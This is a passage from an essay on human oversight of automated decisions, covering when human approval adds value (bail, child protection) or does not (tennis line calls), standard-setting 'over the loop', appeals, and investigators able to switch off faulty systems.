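These remedies are worthwhile only if the official's judgement can improve the decision. Often it can't, because people agree on what counts as the right answer, the machine is far more reliable at identifying it, and the official has no information of her own. Tennis line calls are an example. Keeping someone to approve such decisions adds mistakes or delay, and gives the organisation somebody to blame. Automating them and making the organisation answer for the errors would be more honest.

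Human judgement has a role in bail decisions because people disagree about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, and because some judges use information that the risk score lacks. A child-protection worker who has heard the caller also has information that a score lacks. Automating these decisions would discard that knowledge, even if many officials use it badly.

When a machine takes over individual cases, people can instead set objectives and review overall performance, a position *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "over the loop". This can give them more effective authority than they had before. Kentucky's legislators shaped thousands of bail decisions by choosing one cut-off, and they could debate that choice in public and look at its results. A judge with a few minutes per case can't do that. But people who set a standard rarely meet those it affects, and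 they may not foresee the cases it fits badly.

Appeals bring some of those cases back to a person, and the people affected can supply facts about their circumstances that the machine never had. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking that a different judge actually re-examines the case. It also warns against judging an appeals system by the number of complaints, because people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. Appeals also tend to miss errors in a person's favour, since someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to object.

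Investigators are needed to find the errors that nobody reports. They can check random samples, look for patterns across cases and examine the data the system relies on, such as the batters' heights in Korean baseball. They also need the power to have a faulty system switched off. Wimbledon's chair umpire was busy running a match and was in a poor position to find out why the tracking had failed.

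All of these jobs require people who know how to judge a case. An appeals officer who has only ever read the machine's decisions will have little basis of her own for questioning them, so an agency that automates its routine claims should still have its future appeals officers decide some of those claims unaided.
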